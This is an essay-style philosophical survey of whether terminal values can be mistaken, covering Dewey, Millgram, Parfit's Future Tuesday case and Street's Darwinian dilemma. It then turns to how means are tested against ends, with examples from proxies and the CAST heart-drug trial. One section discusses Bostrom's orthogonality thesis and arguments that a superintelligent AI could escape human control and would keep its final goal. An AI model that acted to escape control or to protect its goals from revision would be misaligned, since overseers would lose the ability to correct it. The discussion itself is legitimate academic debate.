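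Dewey asks why this is absurd. The owners wanted roast pork and they got it. If the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, he argues, we would have nothing to criticise. Their behaviour looks ridiculous only when we compare the pork with the cost of a house and with other ways of cooking a pig. Dewey thinks people who say the end justifies the means make a similar mistake. They pick out one consequence of an action, call it the end, and ignore the others, which are just as real.

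A Humean will reply that the story is about a bad means. Nobody criticises the owners for wanting roast pork, and an oven would solve their problem. The burned houses matter only because the owners also want somewhere to live. This is correct about the story, and Lamb's pigs are a weak example of a mistaken *end*. Dewey answers that people always pursue pork in some particular way, and what they learn about that way can change what they want. If burning down a house were the only way to get roast pork, sensible people would stop making roast pork one of their goals.

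Dewey accepted that we value things for their own sake. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he writes that pupils should at some time appreciate arithmetic, as much as poetry, for its own sake. Otherwise, he thought, they will get less out of it as a means to other things.

Dewey distinguishes between liking a thing and judging its value in light of its conditions and consequences. *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive* discusses a dilemma that seems to arise if this is only a difference of degree. Either every valuation is ultimately an immediate liking, which makes Dewey's theory subjective, or everything is a matter of thought and judgement, which makes the theory a form of idealism. The first possibility is more troubling here, because the woman with the promotion judges her new job by its consequences but also has to judge those consequences. If all she can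 say is that she dislikes them, a Humean will conclude that she has only discovered a conflict between two of her wants.

### Millgram on pleasure as evidence

Elijah Millgram thinks that liking or disliking something can be evidence of its worth. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), he gives the example of Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after plants in offices. She found a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves. To save her employer the expense of replacing it, she pruned it, watered it carefully and treated it with rooting hormone. It recovered, and to her surprise this was "a big thrill". She found that she loved bringing living things back to health, and she decided that her next job would involve caring for them. The experience had given her a new terminal value and a reason for it.

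Displeasure can teach people too. Pat waited tables in New York while she tried to make a career as a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it, fought with the boss and got fired, each time sooner than the last. She could not pay her rent, and she noticed that she was crying all the time. She took a long time to see that the parts of her life that were good for her were going well and that waitressing was the problem. On the first day of yet another job, she quit before taking a single order. She now works for an architect and dances in the evenings. She says that she was avoiding waitressing, not just the feeling of misery, which she took as a sign that she was doing something wrong.

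Millgram compares pleasure with the conviction that comes from seeing something for oneself. If I believe there is milk in the refrigerator, I can open the door and look. I then believe it without inferring it from anything else, and my chain of reasons can stop there without being arbitrary. I could still be wrong, since the carton might be empty. Similarly, he argues that someone who wants a thing is committed to its being desirable, and usually expects not to be bitterly disappointed when she gets it. If it pleases her, she is judging from experience that it is desirable. That judgement can also be mistaken, as the pleasures of a drug addict show.

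Millgram's view improves on the idea that desire alone is evidence of value. On that idea, someone who doubts the worth of what she wants has little to consult except her other desires. Millgram says she can get the thing, or try it for a while, and see whether it is worth wanting. This helps because people are often wrong about what they will enjoy. In Conversations with Tyler's *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life*, he complains that people learn about facts from experience but ignore experience when they decide what to do, because they assume they are supposed to know already what they want.

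Millgram argues that pleasure guided Michelle but was not her goal. A hedonist will say that she wanted pleasure all along and merely learned that trees provide it, but if she had wanted only pleasure, she would not have cared about the trees. Conviction guides inquiry in the same way. A successful inquiry usually leaves us more convinced than before, but we were after the truth, and conviction was only a sign that we had found it. Somebody who wanted conviction for its own sake could spend his time with persuasive salesmen, without caring whether anything they told him was true. Similarly, if I stopped enjoying my friend's company, I would begin to wonder what had gone wrong between us, but it doesn't follow that I am friends with him for the enjoyment.

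A better Humean reply does not depend on hedonism. Buckareff explains it with pints of Guinness in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of the book in which Millgram developed his theory. Millgram thinks a man who has found each of many pints worth drinking can infer that Guinness is worth drinking in general, as he might infer a general fact from many observations, which he calls "practical induction". But the man could also predict from past experience that he will enjoy a pint, and combine this belief with his existing desire for a beer he will enjoy. If this reasoning is enough, he has learned only about a means of satisfying that desire.

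Millgram answers that the Humean must supply a desire that matches each prediction, and that people often have no such desire. We keep facing situations we never imagined, where our existing aims may give us no guidance. If we couldn't learn from experience what mattered in them, we couldn't plan sensibly. Buckareff is not certain that this answer is enough. A Humean can appeal to very general desires that people bring to any situation. Schmidtz thinks that most of us simply find ourselves wanting to be good at what we do, and Michelle says that part of what she enjoyed was meeting a challenge through her own skill. Such a desire could explain why reviving a tree appealed to her, but it would explain less well why she wanted to work with living things rather than, for instance, repair watches.

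Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) gives a Humean account that doesn't need a matching desire. He holds that something is dear to a person if thinking of it fully and vividly would please her, and that acting rationally is essentially looking after what is dear to her. When a child delights in imagining herself on a new bicycle, her delight is the desire itself, not a sign of it. People can also want things other than pleasure. A man can be pleased by the thought of flowers on his grave, and so want them there, though he will never enjoy them. On this account, the pleasure Michelle now takes in the thought of healthy trees means that they have become dear to her, but it isn't evidence that they deserve to be.

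Millgram and Fehige could agree about everything that happened to Michelle and still disagree about what we can learn from her pleasure. Neither can rely on every pleasure, and they deal with the misleading ones differently. Fehige suggests asking how she would feel if she were sober, awake and undisturbed, and he is willing to adjust the details so that his idea of desire gives sensible results. Millgram says that some pleasures are inaccurate signs of desirability, so he needs a way to identify them. He points out that in practice we can check a belief only by comparing it with other beliefs, including ones we get by looking. We can check pleasures the same way, by comparing them with later experiences and with our other judgements about what is desirable. But he has not shown that these comparisons can establish more than whether a person's likes and dislikes agree with one another.

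### Whether some value has to stay fixed

A Humean can reply to all these methods that a person criticises or defends one value by relying on another that she already holds. The violinist judged her ambition by what she admired in other musicians, Kate needed a wish to survive or to find something to live for, and the owners of the pigs could recognise their loss only because they valued their houses. Millgram (1991), in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, expresses the Humean challenge by asking what could support a conclusion about what to do, other than a goal or desire that one already has.

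Even if the Humean is right that every revision relies on some value, it doesn't follow that all revisions rely on the same one. At thirty, the violinist may revise her idea of musical success because of what she wants for her son. At fifty, she may use what music has taught her about patience to question the kind of parent she has been. Later, she may stop playing because she has come to care more about teaching, and ask whether she was ever right to value performance so highly. By then she may have questioned every value she started with, relying at each stage on some values but on no single value throughout.

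If this is possible, the regress does not have to end at a value for which no reason could ever be given, and Hume was wrong if he meant that it does. But a modern Humean such as Williams does not need any value to be fixed. He can accept the violinist's story and say that her reasons always came from what she cared about at the time. He will deny only that experience gave her reasons independent of anything she cared about. Millgram thinks that experience sometimes gives such reasons, as when Michelle came to care about trees. The Humean will say that her afternoon with the tree *caused* her to care about trees but did not justify her caring.

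Even if Millgram is right about Michelle, two people with different temperaments could each revise their ends carefully for a lifetime and finish with different ones. The violinist might find quartets more rewarding every year, while her brother tries them, is bored, and devotes himself to sailing. We need not think either of them is mistaken. It is harder to say the same of a man who enjoys humiliating his staff and whose other aims fit well with doing it.

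## Whether a consistent, informed agent can have mistaken terminal values

Suppose the man who enjoys humiliating his staff has no false beliefs and no conflicting values. He knows exactly how his employees feel, and he has tried treating them kindly and found it dull. He is then an ideally coherent agent. Nobody can correct him by telling him a fact or by pointing out that he wants two incompatible things, so if he is still mistaken, his mistake must be of some other kind.

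Suppose a well-informed man values cruelty for its own sake, and his values seem consistent. Humeans think values can be mistaken only if they are inconsistent or rest on false beliefs. They can call the man cruel, but if nothing he cares about counts against his cruelty, they must say he has no reason to give it up. Value realists think he is wrong about what is worth wanting, but they must explain how anyone could know this. Constitutivists deny that he is fully coherent, but to show this they need the doubtful last step of Korsgaard's argument, from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. The man also passes the tests of fit and experience, so philosophers who rely on those tests must either accept his terminal value or find a further standard.

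Real people are never this consistent, so the debate depends largely on imaginary ones.

### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he minds pain in the normal way, but when he plans ahead he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays. He just has this preference, and Parfit thinks it is irrational.

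Being indifferent to future pain only on Tuesdays looks arbitrary in a way that being indifferent to all future agony does not, which helps the realist. The man in this example cares about pain on the other six days of the week, and the day on which a pain falls makes no difference to how it feels. His preference is still consistent, because he has never cared about his future pain *as such*, only about his future pain on days other than Tuesday.

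The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that truths about value depend on what people value. In her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she replied that the man seems less clearly irrational once we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising her paper, describes the two ways she imagines him.

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the operation, and on Tuesday he is desperate to cancel it, but his earlier selves have tried to make sure that he cannot escape. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. We may then object to what the Monday self does, but perhaps for the same reason that we object to hurting another person against his will.

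In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent to pain on Tuesdays themselves. He feels the pain but remains calm, a little like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. If he doesn't suffer from pain on Tuesdays in the ordinary way, it is quite sensible for him to schedule his operations then.

The blog post objects that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way to tell the date, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference follows a difference in how he experiences pain, whereas Parfit's man cares about the day itself. To separate the two, the post offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

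- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering. It also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems so reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. But the post's conclusion, that real indifference to Tuesdays is as irrational as ever, rests on an intuition that a Humean can explain away. The machine makes the man mind his pain while it lasts, so we again imagine a sufferer who wants the pain to stop and an earlier self who ignores him, and we naturally take the sufferer's side. A realist will answer that the sufferer minds only because the machine has deceived him about the date, and that what he feels is a reason to choose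 Wednesday whatever day it is. This returns them to their disagreement about whether the way pain feels can be a reason for someone who does not care about it.

### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose beliefs and values are perfectly coherent. The Humean view implies that this Caligula has good reason to torture people and that nothing he cares about gives him a reason to stop, and Street accepts this conclusion.

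Humeans can make the verdict easier to accept. The historical Caligula was hardly coherent, since he presumably wanted to stay alive but acted in ways that led his own guards to murder him. Almost any real tyrant also wants safety, affection or admiration, and his cruelty puts these at risk. As for the imaginary Caligula, Humeans can find his behaviour as horrible as anyone else does and say that everyone else has excellent reasons to lock him up, while denying only that he himself has a reason to stop.

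Many people feel sure that he has a mistaken terminal value. It is hard to know how far to trust this feeling, because it is mixed with horror at what he does, which Humeans share. Parfit's man is a better test in this respect, since he harms only himself.

A Humean might also try to explain why we call Caligula *wrong*, and not just different from us. Perhaps each speaker's values set the standard for what he says about right and wrong, so that "Caligula ought to stop" is true when we say it, and we can sincerely disagree with him. But if Caligula says that he ought to carry on, that is true by his own standard, and realists want to say that one of the two standards is mistaken.

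### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A realist who says that Caligula is mistaken has to explain why we should trust our values and not his. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that no realist can do this, given where our values came from. Her target is the view that some truths about value hold independently of *all* our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection. Her argument goes like this:

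1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value or that it has none.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably false.
4. If it has one, then selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and it is worse than its rival.
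5. So realists have no acceptable account of how evolution has affected our values.

People in nearly every culture think that the survival of their children matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures who took danger as a reason *for* doing something would have died early and left few descendants. Street also notes that chimpanzees seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

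In Street's view, our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies later shaped the judgements people reached by thinking. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them. Our considered moral views would then probably be different too. Street admits that such evolutionary stories are speculative, and she presents her argument as showing what would follow if the outline is right.

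To explain the third premise, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and so could arrive only by luck. If selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had pushed us towards that truth. One might reply that people have thought a great deal since then, and that careful thought can correct selection's influence. Street answers that we can examine a value only by relying on other values, as in reflective equilibrium. If selection distorted most of the values we started with, then we have been relying on distorted values to examine the rest.

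Street's fourth premise is about what she calls the tracking account, on which our ancestors judged that they should look after their children because this was true, and seeing this truth helped them to reproduce. Parfit had suggested that human beings might owe their success to their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street prefers the "adaptive link" account, on which the judgement helped our ancestors only because it got them to look after their children. On this view, the thought that one should return a favour works much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, by connecting a situation with a useful response.

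She gives three reasons for preferring this explanation:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value.
- It is clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but nobody has explained how failing to notice an independent truth about value could hurt it. Most animals get by perfectly well without detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves.
- It explains more. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, and many of us now think that this is unjustified. Selection can explain the tendency, but a realist can hardly explain it by saying that it is true that outsiders matter less.

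In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account against its three main objections. His defence is more likely to succeed if facts about value are natural facts. If "good for a person" just means some combination of health, company and so on, then what is good for a person can affect her survival, and it is easy to see why natural selection would have made us notice it.

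Street replies that we would still need to know *which* natural facts are facts about value. Suppose our attitudes determine this, so that Ann's long life is good for her because she would want herself to want it if she were fully informed. Then a long life would stop being good for her if her attitudes changed enough, so the view is not realism in Street's sense. If our attitudes do not determine it, we have to explain why selection would have led us to the right natural facts rather than others, which is the original problem.

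A less demanding form of realism may avoid much of this. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that realism about value requires few assumptions beyond his general views about what there is and how we know it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that this kind of realism requires few extra assumptions, or no more than realism about other high-level properties, but objects that it doesn't provide everything realists have wanted. The comments quote Gibbard's remark that when we decide what to do, we have to think as if some actions had a conclusive "to-be-doneness". Under Williamson's realism, Caligula could agree that torture is bad, as he might agree that a table is wooden, and still ask why its badness should stop him.

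### Whether survival is good

Street says that a realist who gives up the tracking account must return to saying that selection had no relation to the truth. Enoch and Parfit both tried to show that some third fact could connect truths about value with the values selection gave us, even if selection did not detect those truths.

Enoch's version starts from the premise that survival is usually good, or at least better than the alternative. Selection pushed our ancestors to value whatever helped them survive. If survival is good, selection pushed them towards valuing things that are worth having, though it was not responding to their worth. Their values could therefore match what is good without either having caused the other.

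Pain fits the pattern well. A realist can say that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that creatures who disliked the feeling tended to avoid injury. How pain feels would then help explain both why it is bad and why we think it is.

Critics object that this reply is circular because it assumes that survival is good or that pain is bad, and selection would have made us believe these things whether or not they were true. Caligula could defend his values with the same form of argument. He could say that suffering is good, and that whatever caused his values pushed him towards the truth because it pushed him towards causing suffering.

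Realists can answer that they never promised to convince someone who doubts all his values at once. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a related response, made by many philosophers, that natural selection also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to *believe*. If its influence refutes realism about reasons for action, it ought to refute realism about reasons for belief as well. That would make what the evidence supports depend on our attitudes, which seems crazy. An opponent of realism could accept that conclusion, or reply that experience corrects false beliefs in a way that it does not correct mistaken values.

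In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. He takes a single claim about value and considers what follows if it is true and if it is false. Suppose, for example, the claim is that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. A realist has a consistent position in both cases. If the claim is true, selection gave us many roughly correct values. If it is false, we probably are wrong about most of what we value, and she should not object to an argument because it reaches that conclusion.

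The third-fact reply shows that a person can believe, without contradicting herself, that natural selection shaped her values and that they are roughly correct. But it cannot be used to determine whether she or Caligula has the correct values, because it starts by assuming that she does. Someone who was confident that pain is bad before reading Darwin can reasonably stay confident, but the reply gives someone who wasn't confident no reason to change his mind.

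### Possible minds and persuasive arguments

Two claims from writers on artificial intelligence can seem to settle the dispute in favour of the Humeans. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). He imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimal places of pi for ever.

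He says "almost" because a very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes his orthogonality thesis much easier to believe, but it limits what the thesis implies about justification. He quotes Parfit's description of a man who doesn't care what he will experience on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because the thesis requires only that such a man might be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be brilliant at finding means to its ends but lack the ability to understand those facts.

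A realist can accept the orthogonality thesis and say that an agent that only wants to count grains of sand is brilliant but has a worthless goal. Hume's claim that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom shows that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

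The thesis also leaves open which combinations are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a claim about what is possible in theory and then using it as if it showed that a hostile artificial intelligence was probable.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) criticizes an argument that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape our control. Müller and Cannon think it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion does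 not follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon argue that if both premises use general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes hard to believe, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was a strange way to spend a life. They think anyone who denies this of a superintelligent agent must say that it could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so Müller and Cannon ask for a good argument that a more intelligent agent would not.

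Müller and Cannon are right that reflection can change what people want, but they also note that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. A person who counts sand usually has other desires, and can notice that the counting bores her or keeps her from seeing friends. An agent that wanted nothing else would have no such conflict to notice, and might reflect on its goal for a thousand years and keep it. Bostrom points out that it would have a reason to keep it, since an agent that changes its final goal is less likely to achieve its current one. If a realist is right, perfect reflection might still reveal that counting sand is pointless. But Humeans deny this, so the fact that people often revise their goals cannot settle the dispute.

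In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that for every argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not be persuaded by it. His reason is that minds are physical systems, so if one mind agrees with an argument, someone could in principle build another that disagrees with it. He imagines a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at the right moment and switches the output to –3 volts.

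He also gives a rough numerical argument. About two to the power of a trillion minds could be described in a trillion bits, so a claim about *all* of them has that many chances to be false.

It would follow that no argument against cruelty could persuade every possible Caligula. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to plain matters of fact. In his urn example, two minds that start with different assumptions both follow the laws of probability but make different predictions from the same draws. Some possible mind would not even accept that the sky is blue. We don't conclude from this that the colour of the sky is a matter of opinion, so Caligula's being unmoved is not enough alone to refute realism about the wrongness of cruelty.

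Yudkowsky concludes that the power to persuade every possible mind cannot be what makes a claim valid, justified or objective. This rules out the hope, which some realists and constitutivists may have had, that a good enough argument would be bound to change Caligula's behaviour. They can still say that he is mistaken and will never admit it.

### What evidence could change

Some parts of the dispute are empirical. Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced human values. She says it would count strongly against this if most cultures had thought that the danger of dying was a reason to do something, or that people should harm those who had been kind to them. Nobody has found this, but biologists might still show that culture or chance shaped our values more than selection did. That would weaken the dilemma but give realists little positive support, because culture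 can lead people away from the truth as easily as selection can.

Agreement between very different creatures would be more interesting. Suppose we met intelligent beings descended from something like ants who, after long reflection, had come to care about each individual's suffering for its own sake. Realists would take this as a sign that both species had discovered a truth about value, and constitutivists would say that both had worked out what acting commits them to. Humeans would first look for a common cause. Beings who live together may all need to cooperate, and Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive. Agreement about means would therefore prove little, but Humeans would find it harder to explain agreement about final goals, particularly if nothing in either species' history had made those goals useful.

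If the beings disagreed with us, however, no one would have to abandon their theory. Realists could say that one of the two species was mistaken. Constitutivists could say that one had reasoned badly about what action is, though they would have to show where. Similarly, if engineers built a coherent machine whose only goal was to count sand, this would confirm the orthogonality thesis, but realists would still think the goal was worthless.

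Realists would help their case most by explaining, without first assuming that our values are right, either how truths about value affect what people believe or why beliefs about value can be reliable without any such effect. Humeans could strengthen theirs by explaining why almost everyone thinks that Parfit's man has a reason to care about his future Tuesdays, in a way that makes the thought less tempting once people understand where it comes from.

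Medical evidence would help with only part of that case. Doctors could find out whether pain distressed a man like Parfit's on Tuesdays. If he felt no distress, he would be like Indy, and his plans would make sense. But if the pain did distress him and he still cheerfully booked every operation for a Tuesday, doctors could not use further tests to find out whether he had a reason to choose Wednesday.

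## How a means is checked against an end, and what checks have found

Someone who wants a thing as a means relies on a belief about what it will lead to, and that belief can be false. A simple test could show whether an anaesthetic will stop the pain of Parfit's man, though whether he has a reason to care about pain on future Tuesdays can't be tested. Hume observed that we lose interest in a means once we see that it won't serve its end. Realists and constitutivists can accept this, since they disagree with him only about whether reason can also criticise the end.

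### The man who drinks petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. He mixes some with tonic and drinks it. On Williams's account, he had no reason to drink it, because his desire to drink it rested on a false belief. Yet we can explain what he did just as we would if the bottle had contained gin, and Williams says he acted rationally relative to his belief.

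A man who wants gin and has no wish to drink petrol, but knowingly drinks from a bottle of petrol anyway, is irrational, whereas Williams's man is mistaken. Telling him what is in the bottle wouldn't help, because he already knows. An irrational act can still get someone what he wants. A man who wants gin might drink from a bottle that he firmly believes contains petrol, and find that it contains gin.

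A mistaken man may still be at fault for his belief, for instance if the bottle smelled of petrol and he took no notice. Some philosophers think that what a person is able to find out affects what he has reason to do, so that a man with no way of detecting the petrol might have had a reason to drink it after all. Williams does allow that people can have reasons they don't know about. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind the man, he has a reason to open the cupboard. (Williams adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly directly on what the person is doing. Otherwise we would say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew.)

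A bad result doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken or irrational. Yudkowsky's agent gave his sister penicillin because he believed it raised her chance of survival to 0.9, which still left a one in ten chance that she would die. If she dies, he still acted rationally, and his figures may still be right. Checking those figures requires looking at many patients.

### How means fail

Mistakes about means take several forms:

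- The agent has a false belief about what causes what. A man with a cold takes an antibiotic, which does nothing to viruses.
- The agent keeps to a rule after conditions have changed. A doctor goes on prescribing a drug to which the local bacteria have become resistant.
- The agent ignores a side effect. A knife opens a parcel quickly but also slices the shirt inside.
- The agent pursues a proxy, something that usually goes with the end, after the two have separated. A school that wants its pupils to learn judges itself by their test results, and ends up teaching them only to pass the test.

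People easily overlook the side effects of a means because it does what they wanted. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) follows the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in separating a *poor* instrument from a *bad* one. A poor instrument serves its purpose badly, while a bad one may serve it very well but have other effects that people object to, as when someone steals a knife to open his parcel. Burning down a house to roast pork, as Dewey's pig owners did, is a bad instrument in this sense.

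Yudkowsky is most interested in proxies. In his essay *Lost Purposes*, he says that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. A man who planned to drive to the supermarket for chocolate doesn't keep opening and shutting his car door after learning that it has none. But an organisation might pay someone for every car door he opens, because that is easy to count, and he need not care whether anyone reaches the shop. As the story goes, one Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes, and another reported pieces of cut leather as shoes. The officials above them did not look closely, because they wanted to report success too.

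Yudkowsky's explanation is that organisations can reward only what they can measure now, and that information and incentive are lost at every step between an action and its distant result. In one of his examples, the committees that buy American school textbooks never have to learn from them, and compare them by how many subjects each one covers. Publishers therefore include as many subjects as they can, and teachers cover less than a quarter of the book in a year. He also cites a San Francisco Bay Area survey in which 80 per cent of teachers in the first years of school reported spending less than an hour a week on science. He blames laws that made schools prepare for tests in other subjects.

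These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often organisations go wrong this way. Yudkowsky may also be too generous to individuals. A student can start revising to understand chemistry and end up caring only about her marks, without anyone paying her to. A proxy can also fail even when nobody games it, if people were wrong to think it led to the end.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a woman drinks a herbal tea whenever she has a headache, and wonders whether it does any good. She can find out in four steps:

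1. She names the end. She wants less pain, so it doesn't matter whether the tea is soothing to hold.
2. She states what she expects to happen, precisely enough to be wrong. For example, her headache will be gone within an hour more often with the tea than without it.
3. She compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.
4. She revises her probabilities, and drops the tea if it no longer looks worth the trouble.

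The third step causes most of the difficulty, because nobody can both drink the tea and not drink it during the same headache. Most headaches go away anyway, so she can learn little from remembering many that went away after she drank tea. She also can't compare the days when she drank tea with the days when she didn't, since she may drink it only when the pain is bad. She could instead toss a coin at the start of each headache to decide whether to drink the tea. Over many headaches, those with tea and those without would then differ only by chance, apart from the tea itself. In a randomised trial, researchers likewise use chance to decide which patients get the treatment and which get a placebo (a dummy treatment) or nothing.

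People usually judge means from experience alone. Van Berkel and colleagues define these judgements. They call an action an instrument for an outcome, for a particular person, if it has led to that outcome for her at least once and she expects it to do so again. It is an *excellent* instrument if it has always worked for her, and *better* than the alternatives if it has worked in a larger share of her attempts. The definitions refer to a particular person because people differ in skill. Using a knife may be a good way for one person to open a parcel and a poor way for someone who is nervous of knives.

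They recognise that small samples can mislead. Someone who throws a single dart in his life and hits the bullseye has always succeeded, so throwing darts would count as an excellent way for him to hit bullseyes. They suggest requiring a minimum number of attempts before judging a means, and ignoring attempts from too long ago. A darts player's last 100 throws are a better guide to his skill than a record that includes the weeks when he was learning. Ignoring old attempts also helps with rules that have gone out of date. Horses were once the best private transport, and a long enough record would still make them look like the best.

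But an action can have a high success ratio without affecting the outcome. If a man drinks tea whenever he has a cold and always recovers, then by this definition tea is an excellent instrument for getting over colds. Elsewhere in the paper, van Berkel and colleagues say that people's actions contribute to a result only if things would have turned out differently without those actions. Their method of comparing instruments needs this condition too, because it counts only how often the action and the outcome have occurred together.

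New experience can differ from the old and overturn even a careful comparison. Van Berkel and colleagues treat the judgement as an expectation about the near future, which a person can act on and later revise. They say this avoids the problem of induction altogether. But someone who expects the knife to work tomorrow is still relying on the past, as Yudkowsky does when he expects the sun to rise.

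### What a test is worth

Checking takes time and money, so it helps to know how much a check could be worth. Suppose the brother in Yudkowsky's model learns that penicillin works on only some infections like his sister's. If hers responds, penicillin gives her a 0.9 chance of survival. If it doesn't, the strain of the treatment leaves her with a chance of only 0.2, which is worse than the 0.3 she would have without treatment. He thinks the chance that the infection will respond is one half. With the utilities in that model, the expected utility of each action is the same as her chance of living:

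EU(treat) = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55

EU(do not treat) = 0.3

If he has to choose now, he should treat her. But suppose a laboratory can tell him for certain whether the infection will respond. He will then treat her if it will and leave her untreated if it won't:

EU(test first) = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.60

The test raises her chance of survival from 0.55 to 0.60, a gain of 0.05. The whole gain comes from the half of cases in which the infection would not respond, where the test raises her chance from 0.2 to 0.3. If waiting for the result would lower her chance by more than 0.05, he should skip the test and give her the penicillin at once.

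A less reliable test may be worth nothing. Suppose the laboratory is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the infection will respond. Of 100 patients like the sister, 50 have infections that will respond, and 10 of them test negative. The other 50 have infections that won't respond, and 40 of them test negative. So 10 of the 50 patients who test negative would respond, and after a negative result the brother should lower his probability that her infection will respond from 0.5 to 0.2. Treating her would then give her a chance of (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.34. That is better than 0.3, so he would treat her even after a negative result, and he may as well not order the test. If the laboratory were right 90 per cent of the time, a negative result would change his mind, and the test would be worth 0.015.

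A test is therefore worth having for this decision only if some result would change what the agent does. If the brother were already 90 per cent sure that the infection would respond, even a perfect test would be worth only 0.01. This makes it reasonable to leave most means unchecked. But when thousands of people will take the same drug, a single trial can change what happens to all of them, and a small improvement in each person's chances adds up to many lives.

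### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled properly. Studies had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Drug companies developed medicines that suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths. The end was survival, and suppressing extra beats was a proxy for it, which medical researchers call a surrogate measure.

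The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on everyone, and in 1,727 patients one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. So the investigators knew that the drugs achieved the proxy in these patients before they began to count deaths.

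After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 comparable patients on placebo (3.0 per cent). The drugs had made death about two and a half times as likely (the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. They continued testing the remaining drug, moricizine, in a stage that *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) calls CAST-II, and changed the rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. Moricizine soon gave similarly bad results.

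A doctor could hardly have discovered this from her own patients. Out of thirty, on average about one would die in ten months without the drugs and about two with them. Two deaths among people with damaged hearts would not have surprised her, and she could see on every recording that the extra beats had gone. She was acting rationally relative to a false belief, like the man with the petrol.

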